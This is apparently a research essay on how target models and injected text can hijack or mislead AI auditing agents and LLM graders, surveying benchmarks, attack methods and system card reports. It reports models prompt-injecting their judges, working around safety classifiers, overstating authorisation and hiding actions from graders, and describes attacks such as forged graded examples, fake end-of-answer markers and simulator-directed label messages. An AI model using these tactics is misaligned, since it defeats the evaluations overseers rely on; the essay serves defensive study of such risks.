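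Changes to stored state matter because they outlast the text that caused them. In an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to write the summary the user wanted and then ask whether it had helped. Either answer caused the assistant to save a malicious instruction, which affected later conversations. Chang and colleagues warn that a stored rule from an untrusted source may return to the context as trusted guidance. The AuditBench agent's research log creates a similar risk, at least within a run. If the agent paraphrases a hostile sentence in its notes, the sentence takes on the agent's style. On the role-confusion account, this should make the backbone more likely to treat the sentence as its own conclusion.

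Existing benchmarks rarely test these cases. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found mostly visible, plainly worded injections that arrive in one piece, apply unconditionally and don't change the agent's stored state. Of the 36 possible pairs of the less common categories, 15 appear in none of the nine benchmarks.

### Reading closely without obeying

These studies tested other kinds of agent, so the rest of the argument is an inference from what an interpretability agent has to do. An assistant that summarises an invoice needs the amount, date and payee, and can usually ignore any instructions on the page. Chang and colleagues note that an untrusted source may contain information the task requires, so blocking all its influence can spoil the result. An interpretability agent gets nearly all its evidence from such a source.

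That evidence should also change what the agent does next. If the museum chatbot mentions that it answers differently in French, a good investigator would switch to French and ask again. But if the chatbot recommends asking about the museum's loan records instead of its paintings, the recommendation might be a useful lead or a way to use up the agent's remaining steps, and the agent would send the same message in either case. A rule limiting the agent to relevant actions would not help, because asking about loan records is relevant.

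The agent also can't skip everything that looks like an instruction. A researcher would want to know if a target model addresses orders to its reader, so the agent has to read the order, understand it and describe it accurately. Ye and colleagues make the related point that a model that resists injection by recognising familiar attacks must treat all similar text as suspect, including text it should trust. An interpretability agent that did the same would miss findings. AuditBench already accepts some missed findings, because its filter drops features about jailbreaking and instructions.

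Some models can still read injected instructions and rarely obey them. The three most resistant models that Dong and colleagues tested obeyed injections 1.6% of the time on average, even though their tasks required them to read the tool results. In those three, the probe's signal most closely matched descriptions of injected instructions influencing the model's own plan, which suggests that the warning signal had reached the part of the process that chooses actions.

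The injections in that study were side-tasks, which an agent can reject because the user never asked for them. Chang and colleagues tested injections closer to misleading leads. They took 40 AgentDojo cases in which GPT-5.6 Luna had resisted every attack and rewrote each injection so that it concerned the user's own topic, applied only under a certain condition, and altered the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 then succeeded. The sample is small, but an injection that changed an audit's finding would have the same features. The agent would also have less to check it against, because an assignment to find out whether a model is hiding anything permits almost any line of questioning and does not specify what the answer should be.

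## How often tool-using agents are hijacked

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, obeyed about 0.1% of the injections in one test and 29.7% in another. Anthropic published both figures in June 2026, and both are for the model without added safeguards. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an injection achieves its goal, therefore means little without the task, the attacker, the number of attempts and how success was judged. The agents measured here browse the web, write code and handle email, and none of them studies another model.

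### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

The security company Gray Swan developed the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The benchmark's attacks come from an arena where thousands of expert attackers refine their methods against leading models. Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives results for 19 scenarios with indirect injections. The injections are meant to make the agent leak confidential data, take on a competing objective, write prohibited content or perform a prohibited action, such as an unauthorised payment. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Given 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. Figures in older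 cards may not be comparable, because Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors in the benchmark before the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out in April.

### Why 100 attempts are not 100 independent chances

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 9.5%. Opus 4.8 almost exactly matches this figure, but both Mythos models are well below it. Rounding could explain much of the gap, since a published 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give 4.9% to 13.9%.

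The total is also lower when attacks succeed more often in some scenarios than in others, because repeated successes in the same scenario don't add to it. Suppose an agent faces 20 scenarios, and attacks succeed 2% of the time in one of them and never in the others. The average is still 0.1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of breaking the weak scenario and no chance of breaking the rest, so the average over all 20 is only 4.3%.

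This effect is clearer in results with higher success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Reusing the same trick would also make repeated attempts less successful than independent ones, because a model that resists the trick once will probably resist it again. The test differs from the one in the 2026 cards, so the rates do not show how much newer models have improved.

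Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts to hijack Mythos 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45% of the attempts succeeded. Shade succeeded at least once in eight scenarios, though we would expect about 24 if all 40 were equally difficult.

An average hijacking rate over many scenarios is therefore a poor guide to a single audit. The target model may get many chances to exploit a vulnerable combination of backbone, assignment and tools, but if the combination is resistant, repeated hostile replies might achieve no more than a single one.

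### Attackers that adapt

Another weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that a model can do well on it by resisting familiar tricks. An adaptive attacker designs or revises its attacks with knowledge of the model or defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

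Anthropic cites that work as a reason for also testing its models against adaptive attackers. Shade, the attacker in the coding and computer-use tests, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier models on the 40 scenarios, then used it against newer models in the same scenarios. For the computer-use test, in which the agent operates a graphical interface, Shade trained directly on the test cases. The browser test instead uses attacks by professional red-teamers. It counts only injections that the model viewed, and a program checks whether each one worked.

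The table shows the June results without added safeguards. Each cell gives the success rate for a single attempt, then the share of scenarios in which at least one of the full number of attempts succeeded. The last three rows use extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, 19 scenarios | 100 | 0.1%; 6.1% | 0.1%; 4.8% | 0.1%; 9.6% |
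| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 0.0%; 0 of 40 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.43%; 3 of 14 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 |
| Browser use, 129 scenarios | 10 | 5.9%; 19 of 129 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |

On ART, the three models look nearly equally vulnerable to a single attempt. Opus 4.8 was about 16 times as vulnerable as Mythos 5 in the coding test, but the two were about equal in the browser test.

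Two comparisons between the April and June cards show how quickly a good result can become outdated. In April, browser attacks that professional attackers had developed against Opus 4.6 succeeded against it in 119 of 148 environments, but against Mythos Preview in only one. In June, a new set of attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in 19 of 129 environments. Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking resisted all of Shade's coding attacks in April, but in June Shade succeeded against it in 36 of 40 scenarios. By then, Gray Swan had included Sonnet 4.6 among the models it trained Shade against. The models had not changed between the two cards, though the test scenarios may also have become harder.

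The safeguards already in Anthropic's products cut the success rate of browser attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no successful browser attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic wrote the updated safeguards in response to its June results, so a zero on those attacks is weaker evidence about attacks written since. On a newer, more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

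Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harder for an agent to withstand than most real attacks, because the test attacker can practise on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many tries at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the agent and risks discovery with every failure. This argument seems fair when the attacker is a stranger who plants text on a web page, but it is less reassuring for an audit, where whoever trained the target model may have been able to practise on a similar agent for as long as they liked.

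OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks, which are the relevant kind for an interpretability agent, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

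### Automated search for injections

An attacker without a team of experts can use software to search for injections. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this approach on AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They paired ordinary user tasks with unauthorised side-tasks, making 80 pairs across office work, banking, travel and team chat. For each attack, they ran the search four times and tested each resulting injection six times. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the side-task, which a program then checked by inspecting the simulated environment, such as the mailbox or bank account.

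GCG and TAP are two ways to search for injections that make an agent follow an unauthorised command. GCG places 30 tokens around the command and adjusts them using the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. The resulting tokens are mostly gibberish. TAP doesn't need the weights. One language model writes injections in ordinary prose, another scores the agent's response, and the first revises the most promising attempts. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. GCG worked about as well when random guesses replaced the gradients, so access to the weights gave it little advantage.

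TAP succeeded far less often against GPT-5, in 4.5% to 4.7% of tests. Injections designed to work across many tasks had almost the same average success rate as those tailored to a single task pair, but they succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. None of the general injections worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the search.

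GPT-5 mostly ignored injections written as orders from an authority to drop its task, though these often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 fit in with the user's existing task. This is consistent with the small test by Chang and colleagues, in which some failed injections succeeded after being rewritten to match the user's topic, among other changes.

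Success depended heavily on the attacking model's ability. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general injections instead of GPT-5, success against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Some attacking models refused to write injections, and a few wrote one that warned its reader not to trust it. Injections also transferred poorly between model families. GCG strings developed on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used only strings that already worked on Qwen3-4B, so even these rates overstate how well such attacks work in general. If a target model learned strings like these, they would be most dangerous to an agent whose backbone came from the same family.

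### Agents that do both jobs

GPT-5 did much worse in a test built on command-line work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 long tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a service. The agents issued one shell command at a time inside an isolated container. The researchers placed 56 attacks in the files, file names, settings, archives and terminal output that the agents would encounter. The attacks aimed to steal data, alter files, gain privileges, disable protections or install compromised software.

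Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, a language model acting as judge found that the attack had influenced the agent's actions in 19.6% of runs on average. A program that checked for physical traces, such as a changed credential, found that the attack had succeeded in 15.4%. The judge did not count runs in which the agent only noticed or quoted an injection. It agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss compromised runs. The two measures sometimes differed sharply. For GPT-5.4, the judge found 12.6% of runs compromised and the program found 19.6%.

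GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It often treated an injected instruction as a required step of the task and carried it out along with everything else. This is understandable in software work, where a project's files normally contain setup steps that the user expects the agent to follow. Because the agent can do both, completing the task is no sign that it avoided hijacking.

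No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest hijacking rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. Claude Haiku 4.5, the backbone of the AuditBench agent, had a rate of 8.4%. Attacks still reduced the share of tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%, so an injection can make an agent worse at its job even when the agent resists it.

Attacks succeeded in 49.1% of runs on one of the security tasks, so working on security didn't make the agents more careful. Models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, though, the correlation was about zero, so longer runs weren't reliably more dangerous. Some other difference between the models, such as how readily they act on what they read, could explain the correlation across models.

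The program around the model may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 runs in which an attack had worked and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The attack worked again in 22.4%. The reported reduction of about 78% probably overstates the protection those programs gave, because the researchers had run each combination of model, task and attack only once and then selected the successes. Some of those attacks would have failed on a second try in the original program too.

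### How agents resist, and where it fails

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that build up over several steps and give false reasons why a harmful action is part of the user's task. Its main benchmark has 576 cases in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files, email, databases and web pages. The attacker had up to three attempts per case and revised its approach after seeing how the agent responded. The researchers judged success by comparing the state of the environment before and after each run.

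A plain, one-step command to do something harmful never succeeded against any of the four models tested in OpenClaw. An adaptive attack succeeded in 32.1% of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus, 22.9% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21.4% against GPT-5.4 and 17.2% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Against Qwen3.5-Plus, the rate was 15.6% after one attempt and doubled by the third. The agents also finished the user's task in 87% to 92% of cases.

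The models resisted in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tended to point out the injected instruction, check its source and explain its refusal. Qwen3.5-Plus compared requests with the task history and could recognise an attack from an earlier session, but was less reliable at recognising variations on it. GPT-5.4 often skipped the suspicious step and continued without comment. That is good enough for an assistant handling someone's email, but an auditing agent that silently ignored the target's orders might also leave them out of its report.

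In a separate test on a copy of Reddit, a service screened each new screenshot for injections as extra protection for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The attack still succeeded in 4 of 24 cases. The screening also stopped legitimate work. Sonnet completed 41.7% of the user's tasks under this attack and none under the cruder ones. An interpretability agent with similar screening could be unable to finish its audit whenever the target produced something suspicious.

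Of the 185 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus, 144 got past the agent's own security checks. In some cases the check itself caused the harm, because the agent opened sensitive records while investigating a suspicious claim and recognised the deception only afterwards. Interpretability agents have to investigate suspicious claims, so it may be hard to train this risk away without making them worse at their work.

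These attacks depended heavily on knowing the task. Rong and colleagues also took strategies from their earlier attempts and tried them on tasks the attacker had not prepared for, where the attacker could not see the agent's reasoning or refusals. The success rate fell to 3.7% when they changed the goal of the user's task and to 2.8% when they assigned tasks at random.

### What carries over to an audit

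In an audit, a single call to one of the AuditBench chat tools can return 100 replies from the target model, which gives it as many attempts to hijack the agent as the longest ART test allows. These attempts are unlikely to be independent, because replies from one model often resemble each other. A target that has learned a fixed hostile phrase resembles an attacker who does not know the task, but one that can infer the task from the agent's questions and adjust its replies to the agent's reactions would be closer to the adaptive attackers. No test here measures whether current models can do this without being trained to.

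People or purpose-built search methods produced the injections in all these benchmarks. Attacks succeeded less often with GPT-5-mini as the attacker than with GPT-5, which suggests that writing effective injections takes considerable skill. A target model with no practice would probably do worse than these attackers. But someone who wanted to protect a hidden behaviour could first test injections on a publicly available backbone, then train the target to produce the ones that worked.

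The largest difference is that these tests mainly define a successful attack as a harmful action, such as leaking a password, making an unauthorised payment or deleting a file. An agent that can only query a feature dictionary cannot perform most of these actions, so it would appear safe even if the target had persuaded it to report that nothing was wrong. A careful model also has reason to be suspicious of an instruction to upload a user's private keys to a stranger, but a sentence in a report saying that the target seems honest gives no such warning. It could therefore be easier to skew an agent's findings than to make it take the actions in these benchmarks. Tests on models that grade other models' answers come closer to measuring how easily findings can be skewed, because there the attacker needs to change only a judgement.

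## Replies written for the evaluator

The simplest way for a target model to influence an agent is to address the agent directly in its answer. Researchers have tested this mainly on graders, which are language models that read an answer once and score it.

Interpretability research also uses graders. For example, if the AuditBench agent quoted a hostile reply in a prediction, the reply would also reach the model that judges the predictions.

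### The first tests, in 2023

Lermen and Kvapil worked with OpenAI Evals, a collection of tests in which one model can grade another's answers. Their smallest test had ten prompts about fruit, five asking for a joke and five for dull information, and the grader rated how funny each answer was from 1 to 5. The average should have been about 3. With GPT-3.5-turbo, text that repeatedly ordered the top grade raised the average from 2.9 to 4.1. GPT-4 ignored the order, averaging 2.1 without it and 2.0 with it. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that the order was not part of the joke and did not make it funnier.

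Another injection stated a grade, as if the grading were finished, and then asked the grader to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose result was 5. GPT-4 gave a 5 to all ten answers, including the five that were supposed to be dull. It may have only solved the problem, with the surrounding program recording the result as a grade.

The second test used 24 prompts that asked for deceptive plans. The same model wrote the plans and graded how deceptive they were, again from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades.

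| Text added to the end of the plan | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| An order to give the lowest grade | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| A claim that the plan is an example of something that isn't deceptive | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| A stated grade and a sum whose answer is the lowest grade | 2.63 | 1.33 |

The sum had by far the largest effect on GPT-4. If all the grades were whole numbers, an average of 1.33 means at least 16 of the 24 plans received the lowest grade. The direct order lowered GPT-4's average by only 0.29, and the false claim raised it by 0.37. Lermen and Kvapil point out that adding an injection is a kind of deception, so a grader could reasonably raise the score when it sees one. An auditor looking for deception would have the same reason to count an injection against the target.

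In the third test, the injection exploited the layout of the grader's prompt. The tested model had to combine four numbers into an expression with a given value, and the grader's prompt marked where the submitted answer began and ended. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 8 of 15 tasks. The researchers then added an instruction to each task to copy out a passage. The passage contained a fake end-of-answer marker, followed by a fake verdict from the grader and a new, trivial task with its solution. GPT-3.5-turbo then passed 14 of 15. In the one failure, it replied that it couldn't run code and didn't copy the passage, so the passage never reached the grader.

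These samples are too small for precise rates, and Lermen and Kvapil called for larger ones. They did not repeat the arithmetic test with GPT-4. They suspected that a more capable model might make this kind of attack more effective, because GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes had trouble following complicated instructions about what to write. People wrote the injections in all three tests, so the results are not evidence that a model would write one unprompted.

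### Graders in 2026

Newer models resist plain orders much better. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School report, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The grader gave each paper a score from 0 to 10, based on five criteria such as structure and use of evidence. The researchers injected an instruction to award full marks at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The instruction was either a single sentence or a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions.

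The injections raised the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. They raised the scores given by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the stronger models, as its scores for the longer papers rose by more than 10 points when the long injection came at the beginning or in the middle, but were unaffected when it came at the end. GPT-4o mini was instead most affected by long injections at the end.

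GPT-4o mini is also the backbone of HARP, the agent that answers questions about activations by looking up similar ones. The grading result suggests that a developer who chooses a small backbone to save money may give up a good deal of resistance to hijacking. It can't be used as a hijacking rate for HARP, because HARP reads different material and performs a different task.

Graders that resisted the injections rarely mentioned them. The stronger models mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Claude Opus 4.5 was barely affected by the injections but mentioned them in only 0.1% of trials. Graders mentioned the long injection less often than the short one (0.6% vs. 2.3%), perhaps partly because the long one included an instruction not to. Placement made a bigger difference, with graders mentioning 4.1% of the injections in the middle of a paper but only 0.1%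 of those at either end.

Failing to report text addressed to the evaluator does little harm in grading, since only a score was requested and none of the five criteria covered tampering. It would matter more in an audit, where such text is itself a finding.

In the trials, GPT-4o mini, the most susceptible model in the study, extracted the numerical score from every grader's written output. It would therefore have read any injection that a grader quoted. This probably made little difference to the results, because graders rarely mentioned the injections.

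Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, found graders much easier to influence. They tested five graders on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. An attack counted as successful if it raised an answer's score at all, and the average success rate across all graders, subjects and attacks was 56.9%.

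The attacks were of three kinds, each meant to work on any question. The first used orders written by hand, such as an order to replace the marking scheme. In the second, a language model wrote an injection and revised it based on how much it changed the scores on practice questions. The third contained no orders. It placed 32 sample answers before the student's own, all with full marks and a favourable explanation, whatever their quality. Marking schemes often include graded examples, so the forged ones resembled something a grader should use.

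The first two kinds of attack each succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 10% of the time in every subject, and in some subjects they slightly lowered the average score it gave. The forged examples were much more effective, raising the score it gave to 40% of answers even after the researchers added a warning about manipulation to its instructions. By contrast, the handwritten orders raised the score of every answer graded by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

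The two studies disagree less than their main figures suggest. Li and colleagues included two small open models in their average and counted any rise in score as a success, even if it was tiny or might have occurred by chance on a second marking. Wanjura and colleagues measured the average size of the rise, graded each paper ten times in each condition, and used only direct orders. Both studies found that recent Claude models strongly resisted direct orders.

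The forged examples are the more worrying result for an audit. They are closer to false evidence than to hijacking, because the grader keeps grading but applies a standard the attacker supplied. An interpretability agent also learns from examples as it works, using earlier replies, past findings and sometimes other agents' results to decide what is normal for the target. A target could try something similar by filling a reply with invented audits that all end in a clean result. Neither study tested this, and an agent has no obvious reason to treat past audits in a reply as part of its own instructions.

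Successful attacks may leave clearer traces than resisted ones. Li and colleagues read the explanations from graders that had raised a score and often found references to following updated instructions. However, they already knew about the attacks, and they do not report how often this happened for each one. Forged examples might leave fewer such traces because they contain no instruction that could appear in the explanation.

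### Injections that models wrote themselves

Anthropic has reported a few cases in which a model wrote an injection unprompted. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company lists "very rare instances of prompt-injecting an LLM judge" among the behaviors that automated monitoring found during internal use. Anthropic saw "fewer than 10 such instances in the early internal deployment", all from an earlier version of the model, and the monitoring found none from the final version.

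In these cases, the model was working on a coding task and had been told about the judge, a language model that would accept or reject its submission. After seeing the judge reject its work several times, partly for valid reasons and partly because of an error in the surrounding software, the model tried a simple injection. In its extended thinking, it called this a prompt injection. Anthropic believes this type of injection is very unlikely to fool most language models and considers the combination of circumstances unusual. It does not say whether any of the attempts worked.

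The few cases show that a model can decide to try a prompt injection on its evaluator, and write the injection, without a person asking it to. The 2023 experiments had left that question open. The cases don show that a model can do this effectively. We also can't use them to estimate how often it would happen in an audit, because Anthropic gives a count without saying how many coding tasks involved a judge.

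How far these cases apply to audits depends on what the model was trying to do. Anthropic is fairly confident that the reckless behaviour of early versions, which included getting around restrictions and hiding it, came from trying to finish the user's task and not from a separate hidden goal. The judge injections fit that pattern, since the model needed the judge to accept its submission. The museum chatbot gains nothing if the agent approves its answer about the harbour scene, so it has no comparable reason to influence its auditor unless the audit threatens some goal it has. A target that has a task to complete and knows that a model will review the result is closer to the judge cases, and an auditing agent can create that situation in a test.

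Such a test may need to be long, because the model tried an injection only after several rejections, and many audit conversations end within a few turns. Anthropic found it hard to imitate long sessions on networked computers in its automated audits, and the most serious incidents with early versions occurred in such sessions. An audit could therefore run thousands of short conversations and still miss a tendency to manipulate the evaluator.

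These cases were relatively easy to detect because the model named the tactic in its reasoning, which won't always happen. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs, using interpretability tools, that the model was considering how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. In one episode, it seemed to be working out how to disguise certain actions from the grader. This was concealment rather than injection, and the readings of the model's internals may be wrong, but they suggest that a count based on what a model writes could be too low.

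Language models also read much of the evidence about these behaviours. Anthropic used tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise each of several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. An injection written for a judge in the original task would be in the transcript, so the summarising model would read it too. Anthropic reports no case in which this affected a summary, but the search for manipulated evaluators still has to rely partly on evaluators of the same kind.

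Two later cards describe related behaviour. The executive summary of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The summary of Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If such an overstatement was meant for a classifier, the model was giving false evidence to an automated evaluator, though not instructing it.

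Neither summary lists the injection of a judge among the behaviours that monitoring caught. This is weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped, since a summary could easily omit fewer than ten cases. Reasoning about graders remains a concern and has its own section in the September card. Anthropic also found that the September model was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking and at completing hidden side-tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model with that ability would be less likely to label its own injection as an injection.

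### One answer or a whole interview

Unlike a grader, which reads an answer once, an interpretability agent can question the target again. In the arithmetic test of Lermen and Kvapil, the grader accepted "1 + 0" for a task that required four numbers. An agent could have opened a new conversation, set the same task without the added passage, and seen that the target often failed it. This check works well when the injection comes from text in the target's input, because the agent controls the new input. If training produced the injection, the target may repeat it in every conversation, giving the agent another chance each time to notice it or obey it.

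There is some informal evidence that strong models use follow-up questions well. Anthropic staff reported cases in which Claude Mythos Preview received wrong conclusions from agents it was directing. It questioned them further until it had good grounds for confidence, where earlier models would have run into problems. Those agents weren't trying to mislead it, so a hostile target would be a harder test.

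The agent also has to doubt a reply before it will ask a follow-up question. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. An agent with this habit might accept the first plausible reply without checking it. The Wharton trials can't show how often a grader had doubts it would have acted on, since the graders couldn't investigate and rarely commented on what they saw.

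A longer exchange gives the target model more chances to manipulate the agent, and each hostile reply stays in the agent's context, whereas a grader normally judges each answer in a fresh context.

An interview also gives the target information. In the study by Li and colleagues, the automated attacker saw only how much the scores changed, and it did worse than the other two attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because the attacker could not learn from a number why an injection failed. A target can learn much more from an agent's questions. If the museum agent asks three times in different ways whether the harbour scene is a copy, the target can tell which answer the agent doubts. In the coding cases at Anthropic, too, the model tried an injection only after seeing how the judge had responded to its earlier submissions.

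The agent can limit this feedback by asking each question in a separate conversation, because an ordinary target model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. AuditBench's batch tools already do this when they send the target many separate prompts. But some behaviours appear only under sustained questioning, so an agent that used this method to reveal less about what it suspects would miss some of them.

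An interviewing agent needs more than resistance to instructions from its target. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, but the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The

second finding concerns claims made by users, not claims in tool results. Still, a target that told an interviewing agent that its developers had approved some odd behaviour would be making the same kind of claim, and the agent could accept it without obeying any instruction.

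None of these studies used the same model both as a one-shot grader and as an interviewer, so they can't show whether an interviewer's extra chances to notice injections outweigh its extra exposure to them. A fair comparison would use targets with planted behaviours and trained-in injections, and would score the grader and the interviewer on whether they found the planted behaviour, not on how many injected instructions they followed.

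## Feature labels and other generated explanations

In the museum audit, the feature lookup returned the label "reproductions of artworks". A language model wrote that label before the audit began, from texts that probably had nothing to do with the museum. The agent can't ask that model follow-up questions, as it can with the chatbot, so it has to either trust the procedure that produced the label or run its own tests on the feature.

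### How a label is written and scored

Most labels come from some version of the procedure that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2's neurons. A program runs the target model over a large collection of text, records how strongly the feature responds to each token, and picks out some texts with strong activations and some with weak ones. A language model called the explainer reads a selection of these texts, with their activations, and writes a short label. A second language model, the simulator, reads the label and some further texts without activations, and predicts the feature's activations on them. The closer the predictions are to the true activations, the higher the label scores.

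*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The program takes a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 reads five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and writes the label. GPT-3.5 then predicts the activations on five other fragments with high activations and five random ones.

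*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a cheaper pipeline for large dictionaries. Its explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reads 40 fragments of 32 tokens for each feature, which costs an estimated $200 per million features. People will never read most of the labels at that scale, so other models have to judge them.

The usual score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and true activations. If aᵢ is the true activation on text or token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

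r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relationship between them. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator has to match the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

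An alternative is the mean squared error. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, capped each activation at 20, divided it by 20 to get a value zᵢ between 0 and 1, and compared it with the simulator's value ẑᵢ:

MSE = (1/n) Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)².

Here a smaller number is better. The table shows both measures for the museum feature, using four texts and invented activations. The accurate label is "reproductions of artworks" and the false one is "visitor services".

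| Text | True activation | Predicted from the accurate label | Predicted from the false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The print in the lobby is a copy of a Turner. | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A plaster cast of the statue stands in the hall. | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The café opens at nine. | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| The original painting hangs upstairs. | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | −0.73 |
| **Mean squared error** | | 0.005 | 0.39 |

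The scores easily separate the two labels. But suppose the explainer keeps "visitor services" as the description and adds a message telling the simulator which texts the feature actually responds to. If the simulator uses the message, it can make the same predictions as it did from the accurate label, and the false label also scores 0.99.

### What a high score is worth

The score measures how much a label helps the simulator, and nobody checks whether the label gives a person or an agent a true belief. This hardly matters when labels are honest, because a description that helps the simulator will normally help other readers too. But a label can score well and still mislead those readers when part of it is meant only for the simulator.

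Paulo and colleagues suggest using explanation scores as a feedback signal for training explainers. An explainer trained that way would learn whatever wording raises its score. Even if nobody intends it, that could include wording that influences the simulator without describing the feature. Nobody has reported this happening.

Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen examined Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, labels and scores for many models. One of its scoring methods, called fuzzing, shows a language model texts with certain tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens fit the label. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the activating texts had the strongest activation exactly in the middle, because the pipeline had cut them that way. A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, reached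 a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (guessing gives 0.5). The language models that had done the scoring reached 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks on non-activating texts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A second rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969.

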